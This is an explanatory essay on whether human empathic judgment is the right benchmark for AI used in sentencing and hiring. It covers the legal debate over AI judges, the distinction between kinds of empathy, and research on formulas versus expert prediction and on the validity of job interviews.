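# Is Human Empathic Judgment the Right Benchmark for AI in High-Stakes Decisions?

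## What does it mean to judge AI by human empathy?

Judges and employers make decisions that can shape the rest of a person's life, and both have begun to hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). Employers use software to sort applications and score interviews. In his speech *What a difference a year makes*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that judges in China already use AI routinely in sentencing. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes. Vos (2026) explained in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that it drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews.

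Critics often object that AI systems used in high-stakes decisions lack empathy, roughly the capacity to feel or understand what another person is going through. In making this objection, they compare AI with a human decision-maker who feels something for the person affected by the decision. That human serves as the benchmark, meaning the performance or procedure against which people judge whether an AI system is good enough. Whether this is the right benchmark depends on how well such people decide, and on what a defendant or a job applicant may want from a decision besides a correct result.

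### The dispute over machine judges

In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* that AI should never displace the human judge. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepts that AI can help a judge through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case, but thinks it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings". He says judging involves more than analytical logic, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, made a similar argument at the Oxford Union that month, as Telangana Today's *AI can't replace human judgment* (2026) reported.

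Five months later Zoe McCallum, who practises media, data and public law at Matrix, a barristers' chambers in London, put the opposite case in Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026). The piece is an edited opening speech from a debate, written in the voice of the AI model Claude "as told to" McCallum, and a note at the end warns that neither of them necessarily holds the views in it. It is one-sided and often joking, but the underlying argument is serious. In the speech, Claude argues that an AI judge could know every reported case and so treat like cases alike. It would not tire, and it could clear a Crown Court backlog that stood at 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, with some defendants and complainants waiting three to five years for trial. Claude also argues that watching a witness's face to decide whether to believe them, as human judges do, is about as reliable as reading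 tea leaves.

Some of her evidence is weaker than her rhetoric. She cites a famous study in which judges granted parole far more often straight after lunch, but her own footnote lists two papers that dispute it, one of which uses simulations to argue that the study overstated the effect. She answers the charge that AI is biased by noting that 1.6% of judges are Black and 70% of court judges used to be barristers, but those figures don't show whether judges' decisions are biased, or in which direction. Her best point is that "the machine, at least, publishes its error rate." Nobody publishes one for human judges, so anyone who calls them the safer choice is comparing a known error rate with an unknown one. Vos similarly warns lawyers against holding AI to a different standard from the humans whose deficiencies they already accept.

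McCallum was not replying to Sumption, and her speech mentions neither him nor the word empathy. She discusses error, delay and inconsistency, while he discusses moral response, and a reader could agree with nearly everything in both. They address different issues partly because "judges need empathy" can mean at least three things.

### Accuracy, justice and entitlement

In one hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man has pleaded guilty to burglary and is waiting to be sentenced. He has two earlier convictions and a small daughter. In another, a woman has applied for a job in a payroll office after two years out of work, which she spent nursing her father. She is nervous and gives short answers.

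The accuracy claim is that empathy helps the decision-maker get the facts and forecasts right. On this view, an interviewer who senses the woman's nerves will not mistake them for incompetence, and a judge who understands how the man came to burgle a house will have a better idea whether he will do it again. Stephen Downes (2026) defends something close to this in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a commentary on McCallum's speech that extends the dispute to career and academic evaluation. He writes that people can sense countless variations in why others act as they do, even when they cannot name them, and attributes this ability to the brain's 86 billion neurons. He may be right, but a neuron count is not evidence that the interviewer's unspoken sense of this applicant is correct. The only way to find out is to compare many such impressions with what happened afterwards.

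The justice claim concerns what the man deserves, or what would be fair to him, and even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not settle that. A judge quoted in the Irish magazine Village, in a report on judges' views of AI, described the skill as seeing that "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going" and that the case needs "a practical, humane result". But justice also requires treating like cases alike, which is McCallum's point about consistency. If the judge warms to this burglar but not to the next one, who has the same record and an equally small daughter, her mercy to the first makes their treatment unequal. *Law, trust and human judgement at the heart of justice*, the Victoria Law Foundation's account of a conversation with Chief Justice Niall of Victoria, calls for "empathy without partiality". That ideal is hard to fault, but experiments are needed to test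 whether people can empathise without becoming partial.

The entitlement claim is that the man has a right to a decision by someone who can feel, even if a machine would pass the same sentence or a better one. Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, comes close to making this claim. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Quinlan worries generative AI might one day produce outcomes that are fairer and more predictable than those of human judges, and equally learned. He still objects, because a legal system cut off from "qualia" (the felt quality of conscious experience) could become "inhuman". Statistics about error rates could not answer this objection, because he already accepts that AI might produce better outcomes.

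Vos defends a related legal position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026). He argues that because a court's judgment is a citizen's last chance to assert a right, people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after legislation. But the right he defends is to a human judge, and an unfeeling one would satisfy it. A right to a judge who feels requires a further argument, and philosophers have offered several.

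Sumption's prediction about acceptance is a forecast of how people will react, so it belongs under none of these headings. Reactions also change. Vos once held that people would never accept machines making peculiarly human or emotional decisions about their lives. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he withdrew the "never" and allowed that some people may prefer a machine precisely because it takes the emotion out of a decision about, say, the custody of children. Acceptance matters to courts because they cannot work without public confidence. But people can accept a procedure that wrongs them or reject one that treats them well, so a survey of what litigants will accept cannot determine what they are owed.

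### Feeling, understanding and concern

Psychologists do not agree on what empathy is. One review cited in *Empathy AI in healthcare* covered 43 definitions. Still, many researchers now distinguish affective from cognitive empathy, and *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* describes the two as at least partly dissociable, so a person may have a lot of one and little of the other.

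*Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels. A judge, for example, might feel some of a defendant's dread. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* sets out a condition that some researchers add, which is that the person sharing the feeling must remain aware that it belongs to someone else. Without that awareness, it is emotional contagion, as when babies cry because they hear other babies crying.

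*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily sharing it. An interviewer uses it when she infers that an applicant's short answers come from nerves and two years away from offices, without becoming nervous herself. Good interrogators and con artists also have plenty of it.

*Compassion* is concern for another person's welfare, which need not involve sharing their feelings. The judge may want the burglar's life to improve, and look for a sentence that gives him that chance, without feeling any of his fear. Definitions vary. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* classifies compassion under emotional empathy, while *Exploring Empathy and Compassion Using Digital Narratives (the Learning to Care Project)* describes it as distress for another person and the desire to relieve it. When discussing decisions, it is better to separate concern from shared feeling,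 because a decision-maker can act on one without the other.

The meaning of the complaint about AI depends on which kind of empathy is at issue. In July 2025 judges, academics, lawyers and technologists met in London to discuss whether AI can, or should, "be trained for judicial empathy", as Whittaker recounts in *Law, Ethics and AI*. For cognitive empathy, the question concerns a kind of inference, which a system might draw well or badly without feeling anything. McCallum means only this kind of empathy when she says that AI is getting better at evaluating human emotions. For affective empathy, the question is whether a machine can have experiences at all. The accuracy claim seems to require only cognitive empathy, because if the interviewer reads the applicant's nerves correctly, it makes no difference to the forecast whether she shares them. Quinlan's objection depends on affective empathy,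 so a machine that read faces perfectly would not meet it.

### How to tell a good judgment from a bad one

To test the accuracy claim, researchers check judgments against a *criterion*, which is a later outcome or an accepted standard. For the applicant, it might be her supervisor's rating after a year in the job. For a defendant seeking bail, it might be whether he returns to court or whether the police arrest him again. Criteria have faults too, since supervisors play favourites and an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol.

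*Validity* is how well a judgment predicts its criterion, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. At 0, the interviewers' scores carry no information about later performance, and at 1 they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.3 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants turns out to be the better worker about 60% of the time. With a validity of 0.5, this rises to about 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

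Judgments go wrong in two ways. *Bias* is error that leans in the same direction across cases, as when an interviewer scores everybody too high. Prejudice against a group, the everyday sense of the word, is a special case. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, as when two interviewers give the same applicant different scores, or one interviewer would have scored her differently on another day.

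A short piece of algebra connects them. Write the error in any one judgment as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* is the distance of this judgment from the average. Squaring gives *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Over many judgments the *d*s average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and what is left is *b*² plus the average of *d*². The square root of that last average is the standard deviation, the usual measure of noise. So:

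**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Suppose the payroll applicant would earn a rating of 12 out of 20 after a year, and two firms interview her. At Firm A, half of the interviewers would give her 10 and half would give her 16. At Firm B, half would give her 13 and half would give her 15.

| | Scores | Errors | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 or 16 | −2 or +4 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
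| Firm B | 13 or 15 | +1 or +3 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Firm B has twice the bias but half the error because its interviewers, though all too generous, are consistent. This is easy to miss in arguments about AI, where people tend to ask only whether a system is biased. A biased system can be more accurate than an erratic human or system, even an unbiased one.

The equation has limits. It treats scores that are too high and scores that are too low as equally bad. It can also hide discrimination. If a firm scores women two points too low and men two points too high, and sees equal numbers of each, its average error is zero. Detecting this requires calculating the bias for each group separately. The harm a bias causes also depends on the decision. If Firm B scores everyone two points too high and hires the top scorer, the bias doesn't affect who is hired, because the ranking stays the same. Nor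 does a uniform shift affect validity, which is a correlation. But if a judge gives everyone a sentence that is two years too long, every defendant spends two extra years in prison.

Sentencing is also hard to assess because no later event reveals what the right sentence was. Without that criterion, nobody can calculate a judge's bias. But noise can be measured without knowing the right sentence, by giving the same file to fifty judges and comparing the sentences they choose. Vos lists "idiosyncracy" with empathy and insight among the human qualities that a machine may never fully mimic. That quality is noise when it means the burglar's sentence depends on which judge he happened to get.

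### Unstructured does not mean empathic

Most research on human judgment in hiring and sentencing compares *unstructured judgment* with *structured judgment*. In unstructured judgment, the decision-maker chooses case by case what to ask, what to notice and how to weigh it. For example, an interviewer chats with an applicant and forms a view. Structured judgment uses questions, rating scales or weights that are set in advance and are the same for everyone. For example, an interviewer asks every applicant the same eight questions and rates each answer on a written scale before moving to the next.

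Whether a judgment is structured is a separate question from whether it is empathic, so evidence against unstructured judgment is not by itself evidence against empathy. An interviewer with no script may feel nothing for an applicant and reject her over a limp handshake. A judge following a guideline that mentions dependent children may need a great deal of empathy to assess what a prison sentence would do to a defendant's daughter. Freedom to decide case by case leaves room for empathy, but also for first impressions, fatigue and a preference for people with shared interests.

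Most of the evidence is about how structured the judgment is. When unstructured judgment does badly in these studies, empathy is one of several possible causes, and the typical study did not record what the interviewer or judge was feeling. To test empathy, a researcher has to keep the file and questions the same and vary only how much the decision-maker empathizes, for instance by asking half of the participants to imagine how a burglar feels the night before sentencing and the other half to stay detached.

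## Why do simple formulas often predict better than experts?

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the earliest known comparison of expert judgment with a fixed rule, a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 offenders released on parole. Burgess took 21 facts that experts thought relevant, such as the type of crime, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts made their own forecasts. As Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for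 every offender.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl turned this kind of contest into a general test. A researcher gives an expert and a rule the same information about the same people, then checks both sets of predictions against what happened. The expert combines the information in her head, while the rule combines it by arithmetic. Psychologists call the second method *mechanical combination*, which means using a fixed rule or formula to turn the information on a case into a prediction. The test compares only how the information is combined, so a formula can include information a person gathered, such as an interviewer's rating of an applicant.

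Meehl found about 20 such studies. He at first scored one for the experts, but Grove and Meehl later counted the formula as equal or better in all of them. In one, published by Theodore Sarbin in 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had each student's aptitude score and school record, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. The formula used only the aptitude score and school record, yet it predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

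### Wins, ties and losses

The best-known later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), gathered studies of health and human behaviour in which experts and a formula made predictions about the same people. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In an early summary, Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap had some practical importance, such as 60% correct predictions against 50%. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 of the 136 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties.

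The experts won or tied in 53% of the studies, which is better than the reputation of this research suggests, and Grove and colleagues put the formula's share of clear wins as low as 33% in some analyses. But if the two methods were equally good, they should have had about the same number of clear wins, and the formula had eight times as many. The experts also had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less. The eight studies that the experts won had no obvious feature in common that would show where to trust experts. More training and experience made little difference.

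In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call this pattern "The Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more reliably. Because 8 of the 136 studies are exceptions, the pattern is a strong tendency rather than a strict rule.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question. A formula whose weights come from one group of people partly fits chance patterns in that group, so it will predict less well for the next. The researchers corrected for this to make the comparison fair to the experts. The mild correction in the table estimates how well the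 formula would do if its weights came from unlimited data. The strict one estimates how well the existing weights would do with new applicants.

| Outcome | Samples | Expert | Formula, mild correction | Formula, strict correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
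| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The numbers are validities. For job performance, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would turn out to be the better worker 63 to 65% of the time when the formula does the scoring, compared with 59% when experts do. The gain per hire is modest but costs almost nothing, because the firm has already paid for the tests and interviews. For promotion and for academic outcomes other than grades, such as completing a degree, the strict correction eliminates the formula's lead. Before correction, the experts beat the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, and came within 0.02 of it in two more.

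### Where the accuracy goes

Why should people who know more predict less well? The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied a way to find out. In his *lens model*, a person cannot see the outcome directly, so she looks at it through a set of cues, such as test scores and references. Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome as well as a weighted sum can. The other predicts the expert's judgments, and so describes how she usually weighs the cues. Her accuracy, measured as a validity, is then:

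**accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)**

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms as follows:

- **Re** is the predictability of the outcome: the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- **Rs** is the expert's consistency: the correlation between her judgments and the formula that describes them. It is 1 if she weighs the cues in exactly the same way every time.
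- **G** is the match between the two formulas: the correlation between their predictions. It is 1 if her usual weights are as good as the best ones.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above 0 if her departures from her usual weights follow something real that the best formula misses.

Suppose an interviewer rates applicants for the payroll job from a work sample, a test and a reference. Her usual weights match those of the best formula, so G is 1. That formula has a validity of 0.6, so Re is 0.6. But she applies her weights inconsistently, forgiving a weak reference after a good lunch and dwelling on it on a bad morning. If this variation is random, C is 0. If it also has the same spread as the applicants' formula scores, Rs is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Her accuracy is therefore 1 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.42.

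The interviewer has the right policy, but noise alone removes almost a third of the available validity. If four interviewers like her rated every applicant independently and the firm averaged their ratings, the noise would fall by half, and Rs would rise to 0.89 and accuracy to 0.54. For this reason, Kuncel and colleagues think averaging several raters is the most promising way to improve expert judgment.

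Real experts fall short on weights as well as consistency. Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. On average, G was 0.81, Re was 0.79, Rs was 0.80 and C was only 0.05, while people's accuracy was 0.55. Stephen Downes's claim that people sense more about others than they can name amounts to saying that C is large, but C was not large in most of these tasks.

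For tasks in which the judges were experts, C was higher, at 0.17. With the experts' other averages (G 0.68, Re 0.74, Rs 0.83) in the equation, insight beyond the formula adds about 0.06 to their accuracy, and inconsistency subtracts about 0.09. These estimates are rough, since averages from different tasks may not combine this way. But they suggest that experts notice things a formula leaves out, and that inconsistency lowers their accuracy slightly more than this insight raises it.

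### A copy of the judge can beat the judge

The equation implies that a formula describing how an expert usually weighs the cues can replace her. The formula has the same G as she does but a consistency of 1, so it will predict better than she does unless her departures from it are insightful enough. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate the average accuracy of such formulas at 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they copy.

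*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had compared the copies with formulas whose weights were not based on anyone's expertise. For each of five tasks, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. They also tested formulas that gave every cue equal weight.

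| Task | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
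| Value of ellipses, set by experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The copies beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than both. The copies therefore succeeded because almost any sensible weights work when applied consistently, not because the judges' weights held special wisdom. For example, if X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y counts Y double and 2X + Y counts X double, yet the two formulas' scores correlate at 0.8.

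Equal weights can even beat weights fitted to data, because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases for each cue before they do better. The cues must first be on a common scale, though. Grove and Meehl found that adding up raw scores did not work as well as proper weighting.

Some of Dawes's evidence is thin. The 0.19 in the fourth row comes from only 23 students, rated by an admissions committee at his own university. The committee had admitted all of them, so its ratings probably varied less among them than among all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation. In the one published exception he knew of, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial data reversed the result, and the simple ratio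 of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time.

Experts are still useful, because somebody has to decide which cues to look at and, often, to read them. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it poorly. Similarly, an interviewer's sense that the payroll applicant is nervous and not incompetent might be useful as one rating in a formula, if it turns out to be predictive.

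### Did the experts get a fair test?

In most of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula, as Sarbin's counsellors did. Defenders of expert judgment often object that the experiments withhold the expert's usual information and reduce people to a few numbers, and this objection has some support. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which the experimenter supplied the cues with tasks in which people had to find or infer the cues themselves. With more than three cues, accuracy was 0.62 when people worked out the cues and 0.46 when they were given them. People do better when they can observe things for themselves, and replacing them with a formula then improves accuracy less. It still improved accuracy, on average, in every type of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined.

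A related reply is that the researchers picked the wrong experts, and that people who get quick feedback learn to judge well. Practice does help. Average accuracy was 0.60 in tasks that let people learn over repeated trials and 0.44 in other tasks. The practice tasks were more predictable, but a difference remained after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for that. Although they found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment helped, telling people how the cues relate to the outcome improved their use of the cues.

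By this standard, hiring is a poor way to learn to judge people. The manager who rejects the payroll applicant will never find out how she would have done. When he hires someone he likes and she succeeds, he may credit his own judgment, even if his encouragement made the difference. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers tip badly, serves them carelessly, and receives the small tip he expected.

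A harder problem is that most studies judge predictions against outcomes that are easy to record, such as grades, diagnoses and supervisors' ratings, while an expert may be aiming at something more fundamental or longer-term. Dawes answers that nobody has shown why experts should do better relative to formulas as the outcome becomes more distant, and that critics had had 25 years to produce an example. That is a fair reply about forecasts, but it doesn't help when people disagree about what the decision is for, as they do in sentencing.

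A formula can still organise such a decision. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. No later outcome could have proved these weights right, but everyone could see what they were. The formula identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

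### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, so it would be foolish to stick to the 90%. The same problem arises in sentencing. If the burglar has had a stroke since his arrest and can no longer walk, a forecast based on his age and record is worth very little.

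Experts should clearly override a formula in such cases, but other cases feel the same to them. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of its forecasts. If she chooses the ten no better than at random, she will on average turn seven correct forecasts into errors and three errors into correct forecasts, so the total falls from 70 to 66. She improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses. A broken leg easily meets that test, but a judge's feeling that a defendant is truly sorry might not.

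In the lens model, C would have to be about 0.31 for the payroll interviewer to make up for her inconsistency, well above the 0.17 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for experts. This suggests that when experts depart from their usual weights, too few of the departures are responses to real broken legs. It does not show that experts miss broken legs, because a decisive fact that turns up once in 500 cases hardly affects a correlation, however well they spot it.

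Mistaken exceptions can also hurt people whom the expert never considers. Dawes points out that if a university admits a student with a low score because someone noticed her special talent, it turns away another with a higher score, who might have proved just as talented if anyone had looked. Likewise, an interviewer who makes an exception for an applicant she has warmed to takes a place from the next applicant on the list.

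Organisations rarely let a formula decide alone. Decision-makers may design the formula themselves, add their overall impression as one more score, or adjust the result. *Towards a more professional selection psychology* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2025) summarises a dissertation on these arrangements in personnel selection. Decision-makers were more willing to use a formula when they kept some autonomy, and their selections were often more accurate than those based on judgment alone. Training them in mechanical prediction also increased its use.

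That is good evidence that a formula with some human control does better than a human with no formula, but only a comparison with the formula left alone could show that the human control made it more accurate. The case for allowing overrides may be mainly practical, since a less accurate method that people use can do more good than a more accurate one they reject. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital abandon a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had outperformed it. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts start from the formula's score, make only limited adjustments, and record a reason for each. An employer could then check a year later how many of the adjustments were justified.

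## How well do interviewers' impressions predict job performance?

Few employers hire anyone without an interview. In a 1965 survey of 852 organisations, 99% used interviews to choose staff. Interviews also give empathy more room than any other part of hiring, because the interviewer meets the applicant, hears her story and forms an impression of her. If people sense more about each other than they can put into words, that impression should help predict how well she will do the job.

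*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. For job performance, structured interviews had a validity of 0.44 and unstructured interviews 0.33. The researchers concluded that even unstructured interviews had respectable validity, though like many personnel psychologists they had expected interviews to predict very little.

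The type of question also mattered. Interviews in which applicants said what they would do in a hypothetical situation reached 0.50. Other job-related interviews, mostly about past work, reached 0.39, and interviews in which a psychologist tried to assess traits such as dependability reached 0.29. That last figure rests on only 14 correlations, but it doesn't support the idea that training in judging character gives an interviewer an advantage. Structure made almost no difference to how well interviews predicted performance in training (0.34 with it, 0.36 without).

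These figures probably overstate how well ordinary job interviews predict performance. Even in the studies of "unstructured" interviews, interviewers had to rate each applicant on some kind of form, because researchers need a number to calculate a correlation. Most private employers use no scoring guide, and McDaniel and colleagues expected short, conversational interviews to predict performance less well than the ones they had studied.

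### The people the firm never hired

The observed correlations were much lower, at 0.24 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones. McDaniel and colleagues corrected them upwards for two problems. One is that supervisors' ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation however good the interview was. The researchers estimated the reliability of the ratings at 0.60, meaning that two comparable sets of ratings of the same workers would correlate at 0.60. Dividing by √0.60 raises the correlation for unstructured interviews from 0.18 to 0.23.

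The other problem, *range restriction*, has caused most of the later argument. Suppose the payroll firm interviews 100 people, scores them out of 20, and hires the 15 who score 16 or more. A year later it can compare scores with performance only for those 15. Their scores all fall between 16 and 20, so other influences account for a larger share of the differences in their performance, and the correlation comes out lower than it would have among all 100.

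Let *r* be the correlation among the people the firm hired, and let *U* be the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those it hired. The usual correction is:

**corrected validity = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))**

In the 14 studies that supplied usable information, the spread of scores among those hired was on average 0.68 times the spread among all applicants, so *U* is 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Putting *r* = 0.23 into the formula gives 0.33. The same steps raise the figure for structured interviews from 0.24 to 0.31 and then to 0.44.

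*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains a mistake in the use of this correction that Sackett and others had identified the year before. In a predictive study, a firm interviews applicants and follows up those it hires. In a concurrent study, researchers interview people who already work at the firm and compare their scores with their current performance. Nobody in a concurrent study was hired because of that interview, so the range of scores is usually close to the range among applicants. Only predictive studies record the scores of all applicants, so researchers calculated the correction factor from those studies. They then applied it to every study, although about 80% were concurrent, so they were often correcting for a loss of range that had hardly occurred.

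Sackett and colleagues put the validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and that of unstructured interviews at 0.19. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had estimated 0.51 and 0.38 in their 1998 summary, the most widely cited earlier one. The estimate for tests of general mental ability fell further than the one for structured interviews, from 0.51 to 0.31, which left structured interviews as the best single predictor of those compared.

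The correction for range restriction cannot account for all of this. Without it, McDaniel and colleagues' figures are 0.31 and 0.23, which are much closer together than 0.42 and 0.19. Sackett and colleagues say that newer data changed the estimates for some methods, so the size of the gap depends partly on which studies are included.

Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that unstructured interviews have a validity of zero or less in about one setting in ten. They estimate that structured interviews have a validity above 0.18 in nine settings out of ten, though some would still predict performance less well than a typical unstructured interview.

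By the time of the 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues had received reactions by email, at conferences and on social media. Some practitioners were unhappy to learn that they had been overselling their methods to clients, just as computer scientists were starting to compete for the same business. Others were relieved, because they had never matched the high published figures in their own firms and had wondered what they were doing wrong. Sackett and colleagues replied to the first group that employers usually combine several methods. Across all combinations of five common ones, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

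### Is the gap real?

A decade earlier, *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) had used McDaniel and colleagues' data to argue that structured interviews might have no advantage over unstructured ones. The paper pointed out that the usual correction for range restriction assumes a firm hires strictly in order of interview score. Almost all firms also consider references, tests and experience, so the restriction on interview scores is *indirect*.

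This matters because an interview score is part signal and part error. The signal, which psychologists call the true score, is what a person would average over many interviews. Indirect selection narrows the range of true scores but leaves the error as large as before. So if observed scores have shrunk to 0.68 of their original spread, true scores must have shrunk by more. With *R* as the reliability of the interview among all applicants, the relation is:

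**(spread of true scores)² = (0.68² − (1 − R)) / R**

Oh and colleagues put *R* at 0.84 for structured interviews and 0.71 for unstructured ones, so the proportion of the spread that remains after hiring is 0.60 and 0.49 respectively. The correction is therefore larger for unstructured interviews, which are noisier, and both kinds end up with a validity of 0.56.

Oh and colleagues then considered *publication bias*, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a shortage of small studies with low results suggests that some are missing. A method called trim and fill adds imaginary studies to restore the balance. It added 19 studies to the original 106 for structured interviews, which lowered the validity estimate to 0.45, and added none for unstructured interviews. They describe this as a test of how sensitive the result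 is, since nobody can check whether the 19 studies exist.

The weak point in the first argument is the 0.68. It comes from 14 studies, and Oh and colleagues applied it to both structured and unstructured interviews. On average, 73% of the correlations they analysed came from concurrent studies or from studies in which interviewers could see applicants' test scores. They took this as evidence that the restriction was indirect. But if Sackett and colleagues are right about concurrent studies, many of these correlations needed little correction of any kind, and the unneeded correction raised the estimate for unstructured interviews the most.

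The argument about missing studies does not depend on range restriction and is harder to dismiss. In Oh and colleagues' version of the data, correcting for them with trim and fill lowers the observed correlation for structured interviews from 0.27 to 0.20, while the correlation for unstructured interviews stays at 0.19. If the missing studies exist, there is almost no gap between the two types of interview in the 1994 data. Structured interviews probably predict better, since the larger estimates of the gap include newer data, but the evidence does not justify confidence that they predict *much* better.

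Oh and colleagues also cite a calculation that averaging three or four unstructured interviews gives about the same validity as one structured interview. If so, a single unstructured interview is less valid mainly because it is noisy.

### What the numbers mean for a hire

If interview scores and job performance follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants will be the better performer with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the interview's validity and the angle is in radians.

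| Estimate | Structured validity | Unstructured validity | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, no range correction | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60% against 57% |
| McDaniel and colleagues, range correction | 0.44 | 0.33 | 65% against 61% |
| Oh and colleagues, indirect correction | 0.56 | 0.56 | 69% against 69% |
| Oh and colleagues, also adding missing studies | 0.45 | 0.56 | 65% against 69% |
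| Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 | 64% against 56% |

On the most recent estimate, an unstructured interview improves on a coin toss by six percentage points, but the gain is larger when a firm can be selective. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the payroll firm hires the tenth of its applicants who interview best, their expected performance, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is 1.75 times the interview's validity. That is 1.75 × 0.42, or about 0.74, for structured interviews and 1.75 × 0.19, or about 0.33, for unstructured ones. Someone 0.74 standard deviations above average outperforms about 77% of applicants, and someone 0.33 above outperforms about 63%.

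Even the lowest of these estimates is above zero, so interviewers' impressions provide some information about job performance, but this doesn't establish that an informal interview is harmless.

### Confident impressions from random answers

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, there was no meaningful difference between them and the students the school had preferred in drop-out rates, grades, clinical performance or honours.

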